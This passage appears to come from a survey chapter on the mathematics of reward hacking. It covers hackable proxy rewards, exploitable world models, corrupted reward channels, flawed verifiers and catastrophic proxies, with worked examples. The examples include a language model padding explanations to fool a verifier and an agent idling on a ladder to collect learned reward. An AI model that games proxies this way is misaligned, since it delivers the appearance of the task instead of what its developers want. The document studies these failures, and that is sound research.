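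One flat surface through the copy of $f$ contains the points with the same true return as that copy, and another contains the points with the same proxy return. If the surfaces crossed at an angle, a wedge between them would contain points with a higher true return and a lower proxy return than the copy of $f$. Every point near the copy of $f$ belongs to a permitted policy, so some policy would lie in the wedge and the pair of rewards would be hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide. The copy of $f'$ lies on the true reward's surface, so it also lies on the proxy's, and scaling the triangle back up shows that the two original policies have equal proxy returns. The same argument works with the rewards swapped, so two policies have equal true returns exactly when they have equal proxy returns. Since the rewards are unhackable, they can't rank any other two policies in opposite orders,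 so they order all policies the same way.

Ignoring policies that a good optimiser would never produce does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues consider the set of policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give one action at least some fixed probability below 1. Both sets contain open subsets, because adding a little randomness to an optimal or deterministic policy produces one whose close neighbours are all still in the set.

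The proxy 0, 1, 2, 1.5 illustrates this, even though its highest-scoring answer, c, is also the best under the true reward. Two policies can each give c 90% of the time and differ in what they give otherwise. If the first gives b, its proxy and true returns are both 1.9. If the second gives d, its proxy return is 1.95 and its true return is 0.8. Both policies are nearly deterministic and within 0.1 of the highest proxy return, yet the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the theorem also covers the set of policies close to a given base policy, so staying near a trusted model can't make a proxy unhackable, although it can limit the damage.

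### Finite sets and the cleaning robot

The theorem doesn't apply if the system must choose from a finite list of policies. The cleaning robot has eight policies, one for each combination of the three rooms it can clean. Each row below gives the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order. The first four rows come from Skalse and colleagues, and the last is an added case.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Plans in reversed order |
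|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom; kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 0.8 | 1, 1.5, 0 | bedroom; attic and kitchen |

If all rooms are worth 1, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless. But if the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the omitted details should together matter less than any detail the proxy keeps.

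That rule works when the rooms the proxy keeps are equally valuable, but the last row shows that it can fail otherwise. The omitted kitchen is worth 0.8, less than either of the other rooms. But the attic and kitchen together are worth 1.8, more than the bedroom's 1.5, and the proxy ranks the bedroom higher. If the proxy scores the remaining rooms correctly, an omission is harmless exactly when the omitted rooms' total value is no more than the smallest gap in proxy score between two plans that the proxy ranks differently. In the last row that gap is 0.5, less than the kitchen's 0.8.

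All this assumes that the robot can't randomise. If it can, even the proxy 1, 1, 0 in the first row is hackable. If the robot cleans only the attic half of the time and cleans nothing the other half, its proxy and true returns are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward $R$, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to $R$. They find one by gradually changing $R$ into $-R$. This reverses every strict ranking between two policies, and each ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first such tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward is unhackable, but the tie means it is no longer equivalent to $R$.

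The route must also avoid trivial rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is sometimes impossible. For example, the occupancy measures of the policies "always c", "always d", and an even mixture of the two lie on one line, so any reward that ties two of these policies ties all three. Every non-trivial reward then ranks them either in the true order or in the reverse order. The same problem arises with any set of two policies, and the original theorem allowed such sets. The corrected theorem requires that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line.

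Even the corrected theorem may have little practical use. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that the theorem holds because a small change to the true reward can produce a proxy that is almost the same on the finite set. A developer would already have to know the true reward to make that change.

If an infinite set of policies has no open subset, a proxy may or may not be hackable on it. In the four-answer example, suppose the permitted policies are always giving c and every mixture of a and b. A proxy that gives 0 to both a and b and 2 to c is then a simplification of the true reward. If mixtures of a and c are also allowed, the two rewards become a hackable pair. Giving c 40% of the time and a otherwise has a return of 0.8 under both rewards, while always giving b has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

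### When a reward can be simplified

A simplification has a stricter condition to meet than other unhackable proxies, because it must keep every tie in the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set. Group the policies that have the same true return. Within each group, subtract one policy's occupancy measure from those of the others, which gives the directions in which behaviour can change without changing the true return. Let $d_Z$ be the number of independent directions across all groups, and let $D$ be the number of independent directions in which any of the policies differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

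$$d_Z\le D-2.$$

As worded, the theorem counts independent occupancy measures instead of independent differences between them, which makes $D$ too large by one. Suppose there are only three answers, with true rewards 0, 0 and 1. Counting the occupancy measures gives $D=3$ and $d_Z=1$, so the test would indicate that a simplification exists. But a simplification must keep the existing tie and add another, which would tie all three answers. Counting differences gives $D=2$, and the test correctly indicates that no simplification exists.

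For the four policies that each give a single fixed answer, $D=3$. Their true returns all differ, so $d_Z=0$ and a simplification exists, for example 0, 1, 1, −10. If the true rewards were 0, 0, 2, 2 instead, the two tied pairs would give $d_Z=2$ and no non-trivial simplification would exist, because a true reward that already has many ties leaves little room for more.

In environments with several steps, it is harder to see which ties are possible. Skalse and colleagues study one with two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, in which the chosen action becomes the next state. The starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $\gamma=0.5$. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1. There are 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies without ties, but only 12 of them can come from a reward function. This follows from the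 policies' occupancy measures, which imply that for every reward

$$J(\pi_{00})+J(\pi_{11})=1.5\,J(\pi_{01})+0.5\,J(\pi_{10}).$$

So $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ can't both rank above the other two policies, or both below them, which excludes eight rankings. The unequal weights on the right exclude four more.

The equation also limits which policies a simplification can tie. Suppose the true ranking, from worst to best, is $\pi_{00},\pi_{01},\pi_{11},\pi_{10}$. A proxy can tie the lowest two. For example, rewards of 0 and 3 for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and 2 and 1 for the same actions in state 1, give returns of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. But if a proxy ties the middle two, the equation implies that the return of $\pi_{00}$ is halfway between their shared return and that of $\pi_{10}$. The worst policy would then rank above the tied pair, unless all four were tied.

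### Errors in a world model

A system can also have the right reward but wrongly predict what its actions will do. Some agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies such that one has the higher return in the real environment and the other has the higher return in the model. This is the definition of a hackable pair, with two sets of transition probabilities in place of two rewards.

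The geometric proof doesn't carry over because the return isn't linear in the transition probabilities: a change in one transition alters how often the agent reaches every later state. The new proof uses how each return changes when the policy changes slightly. If the directions of steepest increase under the model and in reality differ, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, the algebraic form of the return implies that the model and reality rank all policies alike. A non-trivial world model is therefore exploitable on any set with an open subset unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does. This result also covers near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies, and the theorem on reward hacking is a special case.

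For finite sets of policies, there is no matching guarantee that a safe but non-equivalent model exists. One counterexample has two states, with a reward of 1 for the correct action in each state and 0 otherwise. One policy is always correct, another is always wrong, and a third is correct in only one state. Whatever the transition probabilities, the third policy's return lies between those of the other two. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so none is non-equivalent. Planning is safe here, so the counterexample doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. The conditions that would guarantee a safe non-equivalent model are still unknown.

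*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then relaxes the definition to ignore small reversals. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some policy beats another by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality but loses to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and returns here omit the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so the highest possible return equals the effective horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. An earlier result shows that no policy's return in the model can differ from its real return by more than

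$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If a model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable, adding the two inequalities in the definition shows that $2B>2\varepsilon$. The model is therefore safe in the relaxed sense whenever $B\le\varepsilon$, which holds up to the horizon

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A rougher rule is that any horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is safe, which gives 10 steps here. Under that rule, planning ten times further ahead with the same $\varepsilon$ requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

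Each policy's return in the model is within $B$ of its real return, so the best policy in the model has a real regret of at most $2B$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ within the safe horizon. But $\varepsilon$ itself is not a bound on regret, because the definition ignores pairs of policies whose returns in the model are nearly equal, even if their real returns are far apart.

The horizon formula is exact in the worst case, but in other cases its bound can be far above the actual reversal. In a three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$ and a highest possible return of 10, two exploitable models had errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The formula gave upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52 on their reversals, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, so the model with the larger error had the smaller reversal.

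### Learning from corrupted rewards

These theorems concern whether two given rewards conflict. A system might instead treat its proxy as evidence and try to work out the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why this fails without further assumptions. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only an observed reward, which may be corrupted. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

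Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that any true reward and any corruption are possible. Under that assumption, every policy, including one that learns, has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so an agent that earns 90 out of 100 in one earns 10 in the other.

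The true rewards of the four answers can also be mirrored within the range from −10 to 2, which turns 0, 1, 2 and −10 into −8, −9, −10 and 2. The observed rewards can still be 0, 1, 2 and 3. Always giving c has a regret of 0 with the original rewards and 12 with the mirrored ones. Giving c and d half the time each has a regret of 6 in both cases, half the largest possible regret.

The theorem's assumption is extreme, since it removes any connection between the two rewards. But Everitt and colleagues also prove that agents can do badly under much milder conditions. They assume that some states are certainly free of corruption, at most two others are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian one that uses observed rewards to estimate the true ones. With 100 states outside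 the safe group, both can lose 0.99 of true reward per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1, because each explores and then settles in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. For the Bayesian agent, this requires only that its initial beliefs lead it to strictly prefer some state.

Feedback from other states can solve this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it cannot check the faulty sensor in the shower. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state's reward from other states, for example through a person's careful evaluation. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q=1$, observations from three states are enough because at least two must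 be right. The average regret of the Bayesian agent then tends to zero. However, the limit on corrupt states suits faulty sensors better than human misjudgement, since an evaluator may make the same mistake wherever they are asked.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit for language models trained with an automatic verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. If the verifier accepts all correct answers but possibly some wrong ones, the complete training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can detect the errors. Detecting them requires extra information, such as audits that check whether some accepted answers are correct.

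### What this requires of a guarantee

A hackable pair needs only one change of policy that raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, and training may never make that change. Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for it to happen under idealised training that follows the gradient in continuous time. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then $p(1-q)$. Acceptance never falls during this training, but correctness falls whenever

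$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the share of wrong answers rises from 0.2 to 0.4, correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Training produces a pair of policies in reversed order exactly when the inequality holds at some moment.

Experiments confirm that some imperfect verifiers do much more harm than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model to explain why an automatic access policy allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case, which let them track the true score while training on a flawed verifier. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, and its true score fell from 0.731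 to 0.667 while the verifier's score ended at 0.940.

Another verifier did not distinguish between certain related facts. Its ranking of explanations differed from the true score's, so in theory it was hackable too. But after training on it, the true score rose to 0.844, about the same as the 0.838 reached in one run with the exact verifier. The amount of misranking did not predict the harm by itself either. A verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons, ranked explanations no better than chance, yet the true score fell only to 0.714. This verifier gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

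A guarantee for a proxy that differs from the true reward therefore requires some restriction, and usually it can only limit the harm. Restricting the policies can work even if the proxy and true reward remain a hackable pair. Capping answer d at its base probability still allows small reversals, but it keeps the proxy's best policy close to the true optimum. Restricting the proxy's error is harder to justify. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small maximum error in every state, but all their examples of corruption violated that assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead reduce the error where optimisation exposes it. They have people compare the behaviour of the policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, then use the comparisons to correct the proxy and train again.

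The remaining option is to restrict the optimisation. With the original proxy, the Boltzmann optimiser raises the true return at first and ruins it only with further optimisation, so a guarantee could cover training that stops early enough. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

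## Finding the worst case of full optimisation

A developer who can't rule out a hackable pair may still want to know how bad the outcome could be. In the four-answer example, we can easily see that a perfect optimiser of the proxy always gives d and earns −10. In realistic settings nobody can list the outcomes, so theorists assume something about how the proxy differs from what people want and work out what would happen under full optimisation. Some of their theorems cover every proxy that fits the assumption, while others prove only that at least one such proxy leads to disaster.

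### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits some of the attributes people value. A state $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and its true value $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

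If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Suppose one of them were still above its bound. The optimiser could lower that attribute slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of this model, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x+y$, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is

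$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best state has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a state with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, this lowers its true value from 6 to 4.25.

The damage stops there only because beauty can't go below 0. The final true value would be 3.29 if the lower bound were −1, and −5.68 if it were −10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when lowering the bound can make the damage arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. This condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every $u$, a low enough bound on any one omitted attribute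 guarantees that full optimisation brings the true value to $u$ or below.

Compactness guarantees harm because, among the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can raise the proxy score further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a counted one. The new state scores higher than any feasible state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$. Once the optimiser gets close enough to the proxy's maximum, the true value therefore stays below $u$. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises to its limit while the true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

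Some proxies can still do harm when the condition fails. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is $x+y\le 5$ and the true value is $x+2y$, so moving a unit from $x$ to $y$ always gains one point. The set of good states is then unbounded, and a proxy that counts only $y$ leads to the true optimum. But if $y$ can fall to −10, a proxy that counts only $x$ leads to $x=15$ and a true value of −5.

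The condition usually holds in a world with diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If true value and resource use are both sums over attributes, it is sufficient that each sensitivity never rises and tends to 0 as the attribute grows, and that raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. They illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If attributes can't be negative, optimising a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A feed that began with 4 of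 each attribute would therefore fall from 16 to 14.1.

### What the omitted-attribute model misses

Neth objects that the theorem shows only that the outcome of optimising a proxy would be bad if some lower bound were low enough. It doesn't show whether optimising the proxy makes the actual world worse. For example, if the happiness-and-beauty world starts with 2 of each, its true value is 4, and optimising happiness alone raises it to 4.25.

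Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than $u$, the set of states worth at least $u$ includes everything the resource constraint allows. That set extends downwards without end, so it is not compact. The true reward in the four-answer example, for instance, has a lower bound of −10. Passing $x+y$ through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 also creates a lower bound. The ranking of states and the damage from a happiness-only proxy stay the same, but the theorem no longer applies.

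Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so it must end in a worse state than it started in. The condition holds if the world starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty, because that state is worth more than 4.25 and no feasible state without beauty is, but it fails if the world starts with 2 of each.

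Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and it allows the true value to have a lower bound. But it assumes most of its conclusion, so the hard part is deciding whether it holds for a given proxy. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications, and the condition holds if no number of papers could make up for reducing their significance to the minimum. People who know the field can judge whether that is true, but they could hardly check compactness.

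A related quantity, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss, is the same as regret and helps to decide whether a better proxy is worth the resources it requires. In the example, the happiness-only proxy loses 2.40 compared with the best state, so measuring and maximising the true value instead would be worthwhile if the resources required were worth no more than 2.40.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

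The model also covers only what Neth calls subset proxies, which leave attributes out. A proxy could include every attribute people care about and still weight them wrongly. Cross and colleagues address this with a theorem on "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute in the true value but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than the true value does.

The theorem assumes that the attributes of feasible states are bounded. It concerns the frontier, the feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if fully optimising it takes the true value to $\eta$ or below, whichever optimiser is used. A tradeoff proxy with this property exists exactly when some frontier state has a true value of $\eta$ or less. A proxy that rises with every attribute always has its maximum on the frontier, so full optimisation cannot take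 the true value below that of the worst frontier state. Conversely, for any frontier state, no other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute, so a surface can be drawn that touches the feasible set only at that state. Cross and colleagues build an increasing proxy that has this surface as one of its level curves and that state as its only maximum.

In the happiness-and-beauty world, the frontier is the curve $2^x+2^y=20$, and its worst points are the two ends, each worth 4.25. Optimising the proxy $20x+y$ leads to the end without beauty, even though the proxy gives beauty some weight. Wrong weights can therefore do as much damage as leaving beauty out of the proxy, but only if they are very wrong. The optimum includes some beauty as long as happiness has less than 19 times the weight of beauty, and the proxy $2x+y$ leads to a state worth 6.47, only 0.17 below the best.

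Counting every attribute also rules out the worst outcome here, a world with neither happiness nor beauty, because that world is not on the frontier. Complete catastrophe requires a feasible state that is neither better nor worse in all respects than any other feasible state. Cross and colleagues consider such worlds possible but not very natural. Partial catastrophe is easier to find. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

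### One wrong state is enough

These proxies have a systematic fault. Cross and colleagues also consider a developer who knows only that the proxy is rarely wrong. The world has a finite set $X$ of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect. Training guarantees that the proxy differs from the true value in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states.

Suppose that no state is perfect and that the states are not all equally good. Then some catastrophic proxy passes the test if and only if

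$$\beta\ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

If $\beta$ is any smaller, the test allows no errors, so the proxy must equal the true value. If $\beta$ is that large, the proxy can match the true value everywhere except at one worst state, where it equals 1. No other state scores 1, so every optimiser ends up in that state.

Their example is a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Unnecessary turns cause delays, and the trains crash if both turn.

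| Outcome | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three states in four, like the proxy for the four answers. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and the test would have to rule out even a single error among them.

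If $m$ states are perfect, meaning they have a true value of 1, and the true value takes at least three different levels, the threshold rises to $(m+1)/|X|$. This is because a catastrophic proxy must now underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a worst one. If letting both trains go straight were worth 1, a proxy would need two errors in four to be catastrophic. The higher threshold is only partly reassuring, because with one error the crash could still tie for the highest score, and some optimisers would then choose it.

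The continuous version has no safe threshold. States are points in $[0,1]^n$, and both value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The developer samples states from any distribution with a density and ensures that the two functions differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true value function and every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

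As a simple example, let the state be a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with a true value of $x$, and let sampling be uniform with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. The proof first flattens the two extremes so that the proxy stays between 0.05 and 0.95. This changes each score by at most 0.05, which is within the test's tolerance, and leaves no good state with a score of 1. The proof then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state, $x=0$, and a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, so that the proxy covers the full range. If the spike and dip each extend 0.003 to either side, within the interval, they occupy 0.9% of it. The proxy therefore passes the test but reaches its maximum only at the worst state.

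The proof requires arbitrarily steep spikes. If neither the proxy nor the true value can have a slope above 5, a proxy that scores the worst state at 1 differs from the true value by more than 0.1 over a stretch of at least 0.09, so a test with $\beta=0.01$ would reject it. Smoothness therefore gives protection in one dimension, but this protection weakens quickly as dimensions are added. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.09 fills only about $3.5\times10^{-11}$ of the space, so the same argument would need $\beta$ to be that small. Deliberately testing the worst states also helps. If there is a single worst state and the developer tests exactly that one, no proxy can be completely catastrophic, though $\eta$-catastrophic proxies still exist for every $\eta$ above 0.

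### From a possible disaster to a likely one

These proofs give no reason to think that training would find the spike. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. To calculate a probability, they would need a distribution over the proxies that training produces. They consider one that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning does too. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the probability of a given proxy could be almost anything.

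The answer depends a lot on the pattern of errors, as rough calculations show. Suppose that training gets one railway state wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The crash becomes the top choice only if it is that state and its score exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. Now take the version with 20 switches, let 1% of the settings have random scores, and suppose that no true value exceeds 0.9. About 10,500 settings are wrong, and one of them is practically certain to have the highest score. With a fixed error rate, a larger world gives the optimiser more errors to choose from.

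But if the errors fall on good and bad states alike, the chosen setting is random rather than the worst. Full optimisation then does little damage if most possible states are decent. But if most are close to worthless, as random blocks would be in the Minecraft city discussed earlier, a random error is nearly as bad as the spike.

A developer who wants to argue that disaster is likely therefore has to explain how proxies arise. One approach is to derive the proxy from how people give feedback. Another is to prove a result for every proxy built from limited information.

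### Rewarding a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) takes the approach based on feedback. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that treats the choice as a sign of enjoyment has mistaken an instrumental goal (a means) for a terminal goal (something wanted for its own sake).

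The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$ and leads back to the common state. Policies are judged by their long-run average reward per step.

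With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=20$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, so the best policy averages 0.186 per step. The worst policy stops at the instrumental goal and earns −1 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of $p$. Under the proxy, stopping there earns $p$ per step and the full cycle earns $(20+p)/102$ per step, so stopping earns more when $p$ exceeds 0.198. Optimising the proxy therefore produces the worst policy even if the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is only 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for the end that goal serves.

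Marklund and colleagues express the error as a mixture of a state's reward and its value, meaning the total future reward it leads to, relative to the average. Measured from the common state, the instrumental and terminal goals have nearly equal values, 18.6 and 19.8, although their rewards are far apart. In this numerical case, the worst policy is already optimal for a proxy that puts a weight of about 6% on value and the rest on true reward. By the theorem, the same happens for any fixed weight on value, however small, once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

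A further theorem shows how training could produce such a proxy. Suppose that people compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to a state with higher value. The standard method for learning rewards from comparisons assumes that they are reporting immediate reward. Given unlimited data that connect all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, optimising that proxy gives the worst policy for any $M$ above about 1.01. Training selects this bad proxy, so the result is much more informative than a spike about how likely bad proxies are. However, it relies on the strong assumption that people know how valuable each state is under the best policy.

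The harm also requires an environment in which the high-reward state is hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a low-reward state of high value. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems only for the three-state example, but they point to a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, whereas the agent kept receiving learned reward while it stayed on the ladder.

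Researchers have long known ways to add rewards for intermediate progress without changing how policies rank. Another option is to reward each action by how it compares with the best available action, which keeps the optimal policy optimal. Marklund and colleagues note, however, that agents did poorly in experiments when the learned reward only approximated that comparison.

### How much a designer would have to specify

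*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers every proxy that a designer could build from a limited amount of information. The proxy is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reaches them. After the designer fixes the proxy, the agent learns its environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward lies between −1 and 1.

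Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between two reference points, the contemporary value and the primordial value. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. A highly capable robot with such a reward might rearrange the world into something nobody would value.

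The theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward $R$ that a safe proxy $\tilde R$ must contain:

$$I(R;\tilde R)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,d\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\big).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the unrelated one. The function $d(a\|b)$ is the KL divergence, an average log-ratio, between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The number $p$ is a capable agent's chance of reaching an outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest.

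In the proof, the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each is reachable only one time in a thousand, the proxy must contain reliable information about roughly a thousand outcomes to make it likely that the agent can reach a safe one. The factor $d$ is the amount of information needed about each of these outcomes.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01, $d$ is 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need more than two billion of them. But 2.33 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, which a designer could in principle supply as text. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures because they suppose that describing one safe outcome might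 take terabytes and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them.

The result covers all proxies below the bound, so it avoids the gap between existence and likelihood, but it describes average performance over the assumed worlds, not every case. Its weak point is the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which means that knowing one power cut is bad would give no information about the next. A second theorem lets the designer sort outcomes into groups with the same reward, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, but that step is open to doubt. If a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the power stays on and nothing else changes", $p$ would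 be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits in the example. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, though people may base many of their preferences on what they can get.

### Neglecting what nobody checks

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a milder but very general result. It adapts a classic economic model in which employees shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Here, an AI agent divides limited effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the developer evaluates only $K$. More effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the developer's true goals drive the rest.

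The theorem is that the agent puts no more effort into any unevaluated dimension than is ideal. If the agent's allocation and the ideal one both give every dimension some effort, the agent puts in strictly less, and the total true quality is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to the true weight, which is $1-\lambda$ on unevaluated dimensions and higher on evaluated ones. If the agent put more effort than is ideal into an unevaluated dimension, the conditions for an optimum would require it to put more than is ideal into all the others too, which would exceed the budget.

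Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the developer checks, and writing readable code, which nobody checks. Both matter equally, the evaluation gives tests their true weight, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50 and 50. With $\lambda=0.5$ the agent splits its effort 80 and 20, which lowers total quality by 5%. With $\lambda=0.9$ it splits its effort 99 and 1, which lowers total quality by 23%. The theorem guarantees some neglect in every such case, but it doesn't give a minimum for the harm.

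It also relies on Wang and Huang's assumption that the agent behaves as if it maximised this particular mixture of goals, which goes beyond the axioms they call undeniable. Their statement that distortion is inevitable needs the further condition that every dimension deserves some effort, because the agent may do exactly the right thing if the ideal allocation spends nothing on the unevaluated dimensions.

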